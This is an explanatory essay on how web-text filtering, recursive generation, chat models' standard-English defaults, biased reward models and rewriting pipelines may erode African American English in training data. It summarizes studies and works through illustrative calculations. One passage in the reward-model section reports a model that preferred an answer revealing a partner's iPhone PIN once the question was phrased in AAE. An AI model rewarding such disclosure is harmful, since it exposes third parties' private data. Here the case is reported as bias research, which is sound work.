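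The OLMo 2 developers combined the DCLM filter with the FineWeb-Edu classifier at two cutoffs. FineWeb-Edu's usual cutoff of 3 left 5.8% of the web text, while a cutoff of 2 left 20.3%. The looser cutoff produced a higher main benchmark average, 75.2 against 73.5, so stricter filtering doesn't always improve a model.

These figures measure the loss of all kinds of text, and the dialect loss could be larger or smaller. If two classifiers both mark pages down for a missing *is*, the first will leave few such pages for the second to remove. A grammar-sensitive classifier followed by a word list is worse for AAE, because a page in AAE can fail the first filter for its verbs or the second for a reclaimed slur.

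Using several filters does the most damage when a document has to pass all of them. *Nemotron-CC* instead combined its classifiers to find more good documents, since one may recognize a page that another misses. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about models that retrain on selected samples of their own output. Under certain conditions, selection by several different rewards leads to a stable mixture, while a single reward tends to produce a narrow set. This would help AAE only if at least one of the rewards favoured it.

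### Text that a model writes between passes

A fixed filter can give regenerated text a different score because the words have changed. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents in the style of Wikipedia and scored them with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The change of style would reverse the classifier's decision for about 7% of the documents and let in text that it would otherwise have excluded. A model could similarly make an AAE page acceptable to the filter by standardizing its grammar, but the page would then no longer be in AAE.

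Developers have also filtered data, rewritten it and filtered it again. In *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024), a language model turned FineWeb-Edu pages into questions and answers, and the researchers then ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier on the new versions. They required a score above 2.5, which is practically the original cutoff, since Penedo and colleagues rounded scores to whole numbers. The researchers hoped to find a better subset, so they must have expected some of the rewritten pages to score below a cutoff that all the originals had met.

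With a fixed cutoff, regenerating the training data need not cause a steady loss of AAE documents. A model trained on documents that passed the filter the first time will tend to produce similar text, so most of its AAE output should pass the same filter. If the model also generated AAE as often as it appeared in its training data, relative retention would rise towards 1 and the AAE share would level off.

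The AAE documents that remain are not typical of the dialect, though. Suppose half of the 1,000 AAE documents use only a few features of the dialect and score on average 0.2 standard deviations below mainstream text, while the other half use them throughout and score 0.8 below. Keeping the top half of the corpus leaves about 210 documents from the first group and 106 from the second. Halving the corpus twice more leaves about 44 and 13. Relative to mainstream text, the first group has then kept 71% of its original share and the second only 20%. Counting all AAE documents together would hide this difference, because by the same measure their combined share falls to 63%, 52% and then 46% of its original value, and seems to be leveling off.

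A model trained on the documents that pass the filter gets mostly light AAE, and its output will vary around that training data. When one of its AAE documents falls below the cutoff, it is more likely to be a dense one, so the next model is trained on fewer of those. The share of AAE documents could stay almost steady from one generation to the next while fewer and fewer of them contain a habitual *be*.

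## The case that text generation removes rare forms

On the third view, dialect is lost when models generate new text. Generation preserves common forms more reliably than rare ones, so a chain of models could lose AAE even if nobody filtered the training data.

The claim goes back to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which reported that indiscriminate training on generated content causes irreversible defects in later models. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo, Shang and colleagues, 2023) used the basic set-up of a 2023 preprint by Shumailov's group, but measured the variety of words, sentence structures and meanings in the output rather than task performance.

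### Sampling, fit and decoding

Three different processes can make a rare form rarer, and experiments often mix them together.

- **Finite sampling.** Each new corpus is a limited draw from what the model could write, so a rare form may fail to turn up by bad luck.
- **Imperfect fit.** The model has learned the wrong probabilities. It may have had too few examples to distinguish the habitual *be* from a typing error, in which case it will underproduce the form however much text it writes.
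- **Decoding.** This is the step that turns a model's probabilities into actual words. Developers often set it to favour likely words because the text then reads more smoothly, so even a model that had learned exactly how common a dialect is could write too little of it.

A bigger sample reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct errors in the model's probabilities or distortions introduced by the decoding rule.

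### What chance can do

Suppose a dialect makes up 0.03% of a model's output, and the next corpus consists of 10,000 documents from that model. On average, three will be in the dialect. The chance that none will be is (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. If every later model exactly reproduces the dialect's share of its training data and writes another 10,000 documents, the dialect will have vanished from about 39% of these chains of models after five generations and about 60% after ten. Once it vanishes, it can't return, because the next model has no examples to learn from.

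If a corpus has a billion documents and the dialect's share is 0.01%, the expected number of dialect documents is 100,000. The typical random error is the square root of that, about 316 documents or 0.3%. Chance raises the number about as often as it lowers it, so errors in different generations partly cancel out, and the typical accumulated error after ten generations is only about 1%. A systematic shortfall of 1% per generation would remove almost 10% of the dialect over the same period, and a shortfall of 5% would remove 40%.

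These cases are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact share. Deas and colleagues estimated AAE's share of FineWeb-Edu at 0.0009%. Even at that share, a billion documents would include about 9,000 in the dialect, with a random error of about 1%, so systematic bias matters far more than chance at web scale.

Chance could still remove individual features of a dialect. If a dialect makes up 0.01% of a billion documents and a construction appears in only one in 10,000 of those, the whole corpus has ten examples. The random error is then over 30%, and the construction has about an 18% chance of disappearing within ten generations of perfect copying. This calculation assumes the documents are independent, so the risk is higher if, for example, half of the ten are copies of the same song lyric.

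### Choosing the likeliest word

Temperature, a common decoding setting, raises each word's probability to the power of 1/temperature and then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature below 1 makes likely words even more likely.

Suppose a model has learned that writers omit *is* in a certain kind of sentence 10% of the time. At a temperature of 0.8, it will omit the verb about 6.0% of the time. If the next model learns that rate exactly and generates text at the same temperature, the rate falls to 3.1%, and over three more generations to 1.4%, 0.5% and 0.1%. The proportion lost grows from 40% in the first round to about 74% in the fifth, whereas under the rⁿ rule for filters it is the same in every round.

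Nucleus sampling, another common method, excludes unlikely words altogether. At a setting of 0.95, it keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. If the habitual *be* falls outside that group after a given sentence opening, the model never writes it there. But in a passage that already has several AAE features, *be* may be the most likely next word, and both settings would then favour it. Decoding is therefore most damaging where the text could continue in either AAE or standard English.

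Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when such distortions stay within limits. In their example, a model labels photographs of female healthcare workers as doctors or nurses. Nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two, and the training data has twice as many nurses. A model that always picks the most likely label calls every woman a nurse, and the error carries over into the next dataset. If the model instead labels a random two-thirds of them as nurses, the proportion stays the same. The same applies to a dialect. A model that always chose the most likely form would write *is* every time, even if a third of the sentences in its training data omitted it.

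Their condition, called consistent calibration, is that the model's output must behave like a sample from its training data on whatever quantity one is tracking. It can differ from the training data by at most some small amount, δ. In their set-up, each round adds new human examples and new model-produced ones to all the earlier data. They prove that the model's output then never differs from the original human data by more than

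δ × (all new examples per round / new human examples per round)

Each model can add an error of δ to the error already in its training data, while new human examples dilute the accumulated error. If four in five new examples come from the model, the worst-case error levels off at 4δ in the training data and 5δ in the model's output.

Suppose AAE makes up 0.18% of human text, and its share of each model's output is at most 0.02 percentage points below its share of the training data. If 80% of the training data is generated text, the total shortfall never exceeds 0.10 points, so AAE keeps a share of at least 0.08%. But if each model can fall short by 0.04 points, the limit rises to 0.20 points, more than AAE's whole share, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the dialect survives. An error that would be trivial for a common form can remove a rare one. Without new human text, the theorem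 sets no finite limit on the shortfall.

Taori and Hashimoto tested the idea by having GPT-2 complete sentences over 13 rounds, with the model generating 80% of the new data. They compared nucleus sampling with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. The average number of quotation marks per text, a rough measure of repetitiveness, rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 under nucleus sampling, but from 2.5 to 5.7 under beam search. The increase under beam search went beyond the theoretical limit, and they attribute this to beam search not being guaranteed to be calibrated.

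They also tracked how much of the text a classifier marked as toxic. This share fell from 23% in the dataset to 14.5% in the first model's output. After the last round, it was still 14.5% under nucleus sampling but had fallen to 11.5% under beam search. Toxicity isn't a dialect, but the nucleus-sampling result is an example of a large initial loss that did not compound. However, the set-up kept all the old data and added human text in every round, and the share might have kept falling without them.

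### Experiments on vocabulary and grammar

Guo, Shang and colleagues trained OPT-350M, a small language model, on three kinds of human-written text: summaries of news articles, abstracts of scientific papers and short stories. They used the trained model to generate a replacement dataset of the same size, then trained another copy of the original OPT-350M on it. They repeated this until they had six models, with every model after the first trained only on the previous model's output.

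The vocabulary measure was the percentage of three-word sequences in a text sample that were distinct. The syntax measure was the average distance between the structures of parsed sentences. Higher numbers mean more variety on both measures.

| Text | Measure | Human | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Vocabulary | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| News summaries | Syntax | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
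| Scientific abstracts | Vocabulary | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Scientific abstracts | Syntax | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Stories | Vocabulary | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Stories | Syntax | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |

Most of the stories' vocabulary loss came with the first model, which had learned from human text, and the next five generations added little. Syntactic variety fell modestly at first, then by more than half of what remained. Variety of meaning hardly changed, from 43.7 in the human stories to 42.5 in the sixth model's, so the models still wrote about different things but in more uniform sentences. A dialect's grammar could similarly disappear without any change in subject matter.

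Decoding probably explains part of the decline. For news summaries, Guo, Shang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and a nucleus setting of 0.1, so the model nearly always wrote its most likely word. For stories they used 0.7 and 0.9, which allowed more variety but still favoured likely words. They argue that decoding is not the determining factor because diversity fell under all three sets of settings, but all three favoured likely words.

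They also tried two changes to the story experiment. Adding unseen human stories in each round, about one for every four generated ones, slowed the decline only slightly. Discarding the 20% of generated stories that a classifier rated least acceptable as English made the decline markedly worse. The classifier was trained on sentences labelled for linguistic acceptability. If those labels reflected mainstream grammar, the classifier would probably also reject *She eight*.

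Two studies from 2026 examine which forms disappear first. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, Liu (2026) trained five small models on their own output for ten rounds. In each round, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and trained on them, with no human text added. Liu tracked 17 features of English, ranked by structural depth, which is roughly the number of nested grammatical relations a feature needs. Connecting words such as *however* have a depth of 0, and the subjunctive has a depth of 3.

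In GPT-2's output, connecting words more than doubled, hedges such as *perhaps* rose by 44% and dashes rose by 29%. Question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. Yet standard measures of complexity rose, with syntax trees 45% deeper and vocabulary more varied, because the model was stringing clauses together. A developer who checked only those measures would have thought the language was getting richer.

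The claim in Liu's subtitle that "deep syntax dies" fits GPT-2 better than Pythia-2.8B, the largest model tested. In Pythia-2.8B, features at depth 2 fell by only 3% on average and the subjunctive rose by 4%, while the surface markers more than quadrupled. Depth and decline were clearly linked when Liu pooled all five models (a correlation of 0.54), but the link was not statistically significant for GPT-2 alone.

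Some of Liu's additional tests help separate the causes. When GPT-2 chose words strictly according to its own probabilities, features at depth 2 still fell by 26.5% over five generations, compared with about 11% for shallower features, so decoding settings that favour likely words can't explain the loss. Chance can't explain it either, at least for the common features. At Liu's measured rate of 5.6 passives per thousand tokens, 3,000 texts would contain over 4,000 passives, with a random error of 1–2%. When GPT-2 went through the same rounds of training on fresh human text, the features barely changed. Imperfect fit is the most likely remaining cause.

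The sample was too small to test a rare dialect, though. If a dialect made up 0.03% of documents, a set of 3,000 texts would include none of it about 41% of the time. The dialect could therefore vanish from such a chain by chance in the sampling, which would hardly matter in a corpus of a billion documents.

The prompts may matter as much as the grammar. All 32 opened declarative sentences, and the output drifted towards essay-like prose. Liu treats this drift as a possible confounder, because questions and exclamations belong to other kinds of writing. For AAE, the drift would itself cause loss, even if the models could still write the dialect, because writers probably use it more in dialogue, lyrics and casual posts than in essays.

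In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They started from the experiments with chains of human learners, in which unpredictable variation gradually disappears. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them.

They counted 50 types of grammatical construction in the English output and sorted them by frequency. In LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity by the tenth generation, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic syntactic ones. Irregular verb forms declined by 43%. Rare ones disappeared early, with *wringed* replacing *wrung* by the third generation, but the common form *went*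 mostly survived.

Sample size and decoding temperature both affected the speed of change. One measure, of how systematically sentence structure follows meaning, rose for a few generations before it fell. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 moved its peak from the fourth generation to the second, and cutting the sample from 50,000 passages to 5,000 moved it to the first or second.

Liu found that frequency predicted decline only weakly and that depth mattered more, but Guo, Wu and Yiu found that decline varied steeply with frequency. The two studies followed different features in models of different sizes. Liu also kept training the same model, while Guo, Wu and Yiu restarted from the original each time. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

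The disagreement matters for AAE because its grammar is rare in web text but not especially deeply nested. Leaving out *is*, as in *She a teacher*, requires no nested clauses. If depth determines which forms disappear, this omission could survive quite well, but if frequency does, it is among the forms most at risk. A model that has seen little AAE may also treat the choice between *She a teacher* and *She is a teacher* as unpredictable variation, which chains of learners tend to settle in favour of the more common form. Neither study measured AAE, so this is an inference from other constructions.

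Here filtering reduced the loss, the opposite of its effect in the story experiment. Guo, Wu and Yiu had a larger model score the passages on question answering, consistency and summarization, and kept the top 70%. Irregular verb forms then declined by 15% instead of 43%. This filter favored passages whose content a reader could recover, whereas the acceptability classifier had favored conventional sentences. A filter that selects for recoverable content might preserve AAE if the scoring model interpreted the dialect correctly.

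### Experiments on social bias

Other experiments measure what models associate with groups of people, not the grammar or vocabulary of the models' output. A model could start to associate nursing more strongly with women while its sentences stayed as varied as before. These experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about dialect, though they help show whether a bias grows over generations.

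In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 professional biographies written by people. They then used the model to generate new biographies, trained it on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. In the seeded version, each generated biography began with the first 30 tokens of a real one. In the few-shot version, the prompt included three real biographies as examples.

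To measure bias, the researchers asked the model to choose a person's profession from two options, such as nurse and physician. They compared its accuracy on men's and women's biographies in each of 28 professions and combined the differences into a single gap. Over five seeded rounds, this gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 percentage points, while perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6. The researchers conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear.

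The perplexity figures are weak support for that conclusion, because the researchers measured them on each round's own training text. Generated text tends to be more predictable than human text, so perplexity would fall whether or not the model got worse. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 42.1% to 32.1% over the same rounds. The main evidence that bias came first is from the first round, when the gap had already risen to 15.8 points and MMLU accuracy was almost unchanged.

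The few-shot results weaken the case further. The gap rose to 18.8 points in the second round but ended at 13.5, close to where it started. By then, MMLU accuracy had fallen to 24.6%, about the same as guessing among four answers.

A control supports the idea that generated text widened the gap in the seeded version. When Proskurina and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on the human biographies, MMLU accuracy still dropped to 34.6%, but the gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 points. Repeated training on one narrow kind of text therefore caused much of the general decline, but not the growth in bias.

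In another version of the experiment, each round started again from the earlier model instead of the one that had just written the biographies. With seeded generation, the gap jumped to 17.5 points after one round and was still only 17.9 after five, even though each round's training data replaced the last. At that seed length, however, humans had written almost half of the text in an average biography, and those openings may have kept the later rounds from drifting further.

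## Language models as writers of standard English

Most of the experiments on rare forms used small models that only continued a piece of text. But people usually get generated text from chat models, which developers have trained further to give helpful answers. Chat models write polished mainstream English unless the conversation prompts them to write differently. A more specific version of the third view is therefore that chat models cause most of the loss, because they use less dialect than their training data contained and standardize human text whenever someone has them rewrite it.

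### The reproduction ratio

The reproduction ratio, written *m*, measures the first of these effects:

m = (dialect share of a model's output) / (dialect share of its training data)

The compounding rule for filters assumed that a model copies its training distribution exactly, so that m is 1. If AAE makes up 1% of a raw corpus, a filter with r = 0.7 reduces its share to about 0.70%. If m is 0.5 rather than 1, a model trained on the filtered corpus writes AAE about 0.35% of the time. That is 35% of the original share, roughly what three rounds of filtering alone would leave. If each new corpus consisted only of the previous model's output, a second round with the same values would leave about 12% of the original share, and a third about 4%.

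Later rounds may be less severe, because r can rise towards 1 when the filter is fixed. If r reached 1 after the first round, about 18% of the original share would remain after the second and 9% after the third. These values are invented, but they show that a low m can continue the loss after the filter has stopped contributing.

A model's m varies with what people ask it to write. The same model could have an m near zero for business letters and above 1 for song lyrics. The effect on later corpora depends on the average m over the text that people publish or that developers use for training.

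### How a chat model comes to write less dialect

Preference training is the first step that can lower m. Developers show people pairs of answers and have them choose the better one. They train a reward model to predict these choices by scoring each answer, then adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher. Ferbach and colleagues found that such tuning can be equivalent to several rounds of selection and retraining. If one round multiplied the odds of AAE by 0.7, a tuning run equivalent to two rounds would multiply them by 0.49, bringing m down to about 0.5.

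In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against AAE. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated the prompts and answers into AAE with rules that change grammar and spelling. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model scored a refusal above an answer that gave out a partner's iPhone PIN, but reversed that ranking when the question became *What my partner iPhone PIN?*

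The researchers also compared scores for the same answers in the two varieties. Every model scored the mainstream versions higher on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Mainstream answers still scored higher when the prompt was in AAE, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. A chat model tuned on these scores would therefore learn to answer AAE in mainstream English.

Clumsy translation may explain part of the penalty. AAE-speaking linguistics students rated texts produced with the spelling rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues repeated the comparison on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, mostly starting from tweets. Nine models scored the AAE versions significantly higher, six scored the mainstream versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. This second test also has a weakness, because reward models normally score answers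 to a prompt and were given none here. The models are clearly biased against rule-made AAE, but it is unclear whether they are biased against natural AAE.

Developers can also put standing instructions, known as a system prompt, before every conversation. An instruction to sound professional would probably suppress AAE. The available evidence, though, concerns instructions about national varieties, and it suggests that models do not always follow them. In tests reported by *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), models asked simply for "English" mostly wrote American English. Asking for British English shifted the output but did not always remove the American default. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) cites a similar observation, that ChatGPT often returned to American norms after a user told it to use British ones.

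Users' expectations also favor mainstream English. Someone who wants a cover letter usually expects it to be in mainstream English, whatever they speak at home. Mire and colleagues cite research on AAE speakers who switch to mainstream English before using language technology because they get better results that way. Switching removes the context that might have led a model to reply in AAE. They also cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot lower when it used the dialect, so developers may have some reason to keep mainstream English as the default.

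In the last stage, decoding, settings that favour likely words make the less common form even rarer, as the earlier example of the omitted *is* showed. When a preference-trained model responds to a request in mainstream English, that form will usually be the AAE one.

### Replies to people who write in AAE

For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) sent about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English to GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. They chose ten distinctive features of each variety and counted how often these appeared in the messages and the replies. The AAE messages contained 63 instances and the replies only two, or 3%. The figure was 78% for standard American English, 72% for standard British English and between 2% and 16% for the other seven varieties.

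The contrast between 78% and 3% overstates the bias somewhat. Many of the standard features, such as the *-s* in *that helps*, are ordinary grammar that almost any reply would use, while the habitual *be* fits only certain sentences. The model was also replying to the user's text rather than rewriting it, and a person from elsewhere would not normally reply in the user's dialect. Still, the model introduced no new features of any non-standard variety, as one would expect from a writer of standard English that occasionally repeats the user's words.

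Models newer than GPT-3.5 have the same tendency. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, used recorded interviews in which Black interviewers talked with people they knew well. They took 100 excerpts of five turns each and had two models from April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, write 50 versions of the turn that followed each excerpt. The researchers gave the models a one-line summary of what the speaker actually said next but did not mention dialect. They ran Gemini both with and without its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering.

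An automatic classifier looked for five AAE features in the results, including the habitual *be* and the missing copula.

| Who wrote the next turn | Turns with at least one AAE feature | Relative to the human turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human speakers | 14% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.5% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 7.1% | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 5.0% | 0.36 |

The last column, calculated from the percentages, comes closest to measuring m for AAE in a current type of chat model. It differs from m because it compares the output with what people said in the same conversations, not with the training data. It is also imprecise because there were only 100 human turns. The true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 22%, which would put the ratio for GPT-4.1 mini between roughly 0.34 and 0.88.

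The set-up was favourable to AAE in other respects. The models were continuing a transcript that often contained the dialect, and the prompt wasn't framed as a chat with an assistant. The models sampled words from their unmodified probabilities, at a temperature of 1 with no nucleus cutoff, so settings that favour likely words can't explain the shortfall. The ratio is probably lower in ordinary use.

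AAE also appeared very unevenly across conversations. Gemini without reasoning produced a detectable AAE feature in only 56 of the 100 conversations, and in those, a median of four out of 50 versions had one. In a handful of conversations, nearly every version had one, so some contexts evidently bring out the dialect strongly.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models on 17,479 tweets from a corpus of AAE. Another model translated the tweets into standard English, and the researchers split both versions into an opening and a continuation. All six models gave the standard continuation a higher probability than the AAE one, even when the opening was in AAE. The effect was strongest for negative concord, the use of several negative words to express one negation, as in *ain't nobody*.

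The probabilities should be treated with caution because a language model wrote the standard versions, and one model's text tends to be predictable to another, whereas human tweets contain slang and odd spellings in any dialect. When the researchers offered the two continuations as a multiple-choice question, the results were less uniform. After an AAE opening, Gemma 3 chose the AAE continuation 63.4% of the time, but only 42.9% of the time on a separate test set from the same corpus. On that separate set, the other five models chose it between 29.5% and 43.8% of the time.

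None of the tested models dates from 2026, so the newest models' defaults could be better or worse. For older models, the results support an m well below 1, but they do not support the claim that generation causes the largest loss. A ratio of 0.36 to 0.54 is lower than the r of about 0.68 for C4's word list, but the AAE shares that Deas and colleagues estimated for different corpora vary by a factor of more than 20. Although those corpora differ in more than their filters, strict filtering may remove far more AAE in one pass than a chat model's defaults do.

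### Dialect on request

A model that rarely writes AAE may still be able to. In De Timmerman and colleagues' experiment, Gemini with reasoning wrote the least AAE but was by far the best at recognizing it. With prompts it had written for itself, it scored 0.91 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed features and false alarms, compared with 0.69 without reasoning. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning, which relies heavily on mathematics and code, may push a model's writing towards standard English without weakening its knowledge of the dialect.

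The experiment on open-weight models gives more direct evidence of hidden ability. It measured the average difference between the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, for AAE tweets and for their standard translations. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations at four layers while the model was running raised the rate at which the models matched an AAE opening with an AAE continuation by 18 to 24 percentage points, without any retraining. The rate for standard English changed by at most 3 points. Three AAE speakers on the research team, who did not know which text was which, judged the altered model's continuation the better dialect match in 73.0% of 200 cases and the original's in 9.8%. They flagged the altered model's text as exaggerated in 5.1% of cases, compared with 35.2% for the original's.

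Most people can't alter a model's activations, though, so they have to ask for a dialect in words. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked three models from 2024 for tweets in AAE and compared their grammar with that of real tweets. The rates are per 10,000 sentences.

| Feature | Human tweets | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
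|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual *be* | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Missing copula | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |
| *Ain't* | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |

All three models could produce African American English (AAE), but they sometimes overused some of its features. GPT-4o mini used the habitual *be* twice as often as people did, while Llama 3 used it a tenth as often as people but wrote *ain't* more than three times as often. When the researchers asked for long interview answers instead, all three models used the habitual *be* less than half as often as the human speakers. The models also often used AAE features with different grammatical subjects than people did. For instance, people in the interviews quite often put the habitual *be* after *everybody*, and none of the models did.

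The content was often stereotyped as well. Dunlap and McCoy found repeated stories of absent fathers, dangerous streets and escape through basketball. Fleisig and colleagues had already reported that telling GPT-3.5 to imitate a user's variety made its replies more stereotyped and less responsive to what the user had written. GPT-4 understood the messages better but produced even more stereotypes. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports that a model-based converter distorted AAE in another way, by relying on spellings such as *dat* for *that*, which made it a poor source of written AAE.

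A model that produces little AAE by default may still be able to write it, and a request can raise m, even above 1 for a particular feature. But the next model learns from the text that people actually generate, so if few people ask for AAE, a later corpus will contain little model-written AAE. If many do, the number of AAE documents could stay steady while their grammar and subject matter become less like those of human speakers.

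### Web pages rewritten for pretraining

A chat model's default to standard English affects training data more directly when developers use the model to rewrite the corpus. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) introduced WRAP, a method in which a model paraphrases web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. Developers then train a new model on both the paraphrases and the original pages. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on C4 and question-and-answer paraphrases of it, predicted the text in a varied test collection better than models trained on twice as much real text.

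Other teams have extended the rewriting approach. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), which applies rewriting to Portuguese, describes how *Nemotron-CC* combines rephrasing with its quality classifiers. It also cites REWIRE, a method that can extract useful text from lower-quality pages. Developers now commonly use such corpora to build models. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the English web text for A.X K2, a model trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, came mainly from a later version of the Nemotron corpus.

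The rewriting models are chat models. *RePro* (2025), a paper on a competing method, lists them as Mistral-7B-Instruct for WRAP's Wikipedia style and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for REWIRE. A prompt for Wikipedia style is effectively a prompt for standard English, even though it doesn't mention dialect. A model could turn an AAE page about a church supper into an encyclopedic account that would keep the facts but probably lose every habitual *be*.

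Keeping the original pages alongside the rewritten ones limits the loss of dialect. Suppose a developer starts from C4, whose word list has an r of about 0.68, and adds one rewritten version of every page. If none of the rewritten versions is in AAE, the dialect's share of the documents halves, to about 34% of its value before the word list was applied, and it falls to zero if the developer keeps only the rewritten versions. Rewriting pages that a quality filter would have rejected could also hide the loss, because a check of which pages or topics survived would show an improvement.

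No one appears to have published a count of AAE features before and after such a rewrite, and the checks that developers make are too general to replace one. *Recycling the Web* (2025), the paper on REWIRE, counts distinct pairs of neighbouring words and finds somewhat fewer in rewritten text than in raw text. It also maps 1,000 documents of each kind by similarity, and the Wikipedia-style versions mostly cluster separately. But if AAE makes up 0.18% of documents, as Deas and colleagues estimated for a lightly filtered corpus, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two AAE documents, and both could lose their dialect without visibly changing the map.

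The closest measurements are of varieties other than AAE. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) tracked 108 markers of politeness and social relations in World Englishes, such as the Indian English *Kindly revert back*, and found that writing assistance from open models erased 71.5% of them. If AAE features disappeared at that rate, their frequency would fall to about 29% of its original value. Adding a filter with r = 0.7 would reduce it to about 20%. These estimates are rough, because a model might treat a polite phrase differently from a missing verb.

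Rewriting can affect even a prestigious variety. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), a classifier tried to identify writers' language backgrounds from research abstracts. After GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts, the classifier recognized as few as 11% of the British ones in one period, but more of the American ones than it had before the rewriting. British academics already write formal standard English, so rewriting could remove many more dialect features from an AAE writer's text.

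Models can produce dialect on request, so a developer could tell the rewriting model to keep the dialect of the original page. The results for imitation suggest that someone would have to check whether the model had preserved the writer's AAE or replaced it with a caricature.

### Human writing after an assistant has edited it

Writing assistants also shift text that people regard as their own toward standard English. Someone drafts a post, accepts the suggested corrections and publishes it under their name. A later crawl collects it as human writing, and a detector for synthetic text may not flag it.

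Several studies have found that assistants make different people's writing more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomized trials in which using a language model made people's writing more uniform and influenced the opinions they expressed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which writing with a chat-tuned model made different authors' argumentative essays less varied. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that when a model polished a text, it preserved the meaning but weakened the clues to the author's personal traits. The study's evidence was weaker for news articles, where it found no predictive link between AI use and growing uniformity, possibly because newsrooms limit the use of AI.

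When language models correct a text, they can also remove wording that isn't a mistake. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) follows one essay by an English learner from a Hindi-speaking background. The model fixed missing articles and prepositions, but it also cut back the writer's repeated *As we know*, a way of presenting shared knowledge that is compatible with Indian English. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how common such changes are.

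Software can also pressure writers directly. In interviews for *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Black users described seeing red lines under words they knew they had spelled correctly. One objected that "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong", but others came to doubt their own knowledge and accepted suggestions that didn't fit the context. Spell checkers are much older than chat models, so people were already under some of this pressure when they wrote the pages in early web corpora.

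If assistants reduce the amount of AAE that people publish, the argument about fresh crawls weakens. The earlier example assumed that every new crawl contained 1% AAE. Suppose instead that the share on the raw web falls by 5% of its value each year. After ten years the share would be about 0.60%, and a filter with an r of 0.7 would leave about 0.42% instead of 0.70%, even if the developer had removed every page written entirely by a model.

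No one has measured such a decline for AAE. The studies of assistants mostly used essays, abstracts and professional messages, which many AAE speakers would have written in mainstream English anyway. People may be less likely to run a joke to a friend or a song lyric through an assistant, and most written AAE probably comes from web text of that kind.

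## The case that retained human text limits the loss

In most experiments where rare forms disappeared, the researchers discarded the human text after the first round, whereas developers usually keep theirs. If developers keep old human pages in the corpus and continue to add new ones, those pages will keep supplying the dialect that filters remove and models underproduce, and the loss may level off.

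Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that real training sets have grown. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, presumably with human and generated text accumulating together. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, object that many alarming results assume each model trains only on its predecessor's output, although "the entire internet is not deleted" when training ends. Schaeffer, in *shumailov nature 2024 comments*, makes a similar complaint about Shumailov and colleagues' best-known paper, in which even the experiment that kept a random 10% of the original data replaced the other 90%, and the dataset never grew.

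These papers share several authors, so they are not independent evidence. They are also less reassuring about dialects than about models in general. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some concerning a model's average error on real data and others the loss of rare data. They predict that average error will not grow without limit, but they expect some rare data to be lost, often harming marginalized groups. As far as they know, nobody has worked out how collapse defined as the loss of rare data depends on whether data accumulate.

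### Replacing or keeping the original stories

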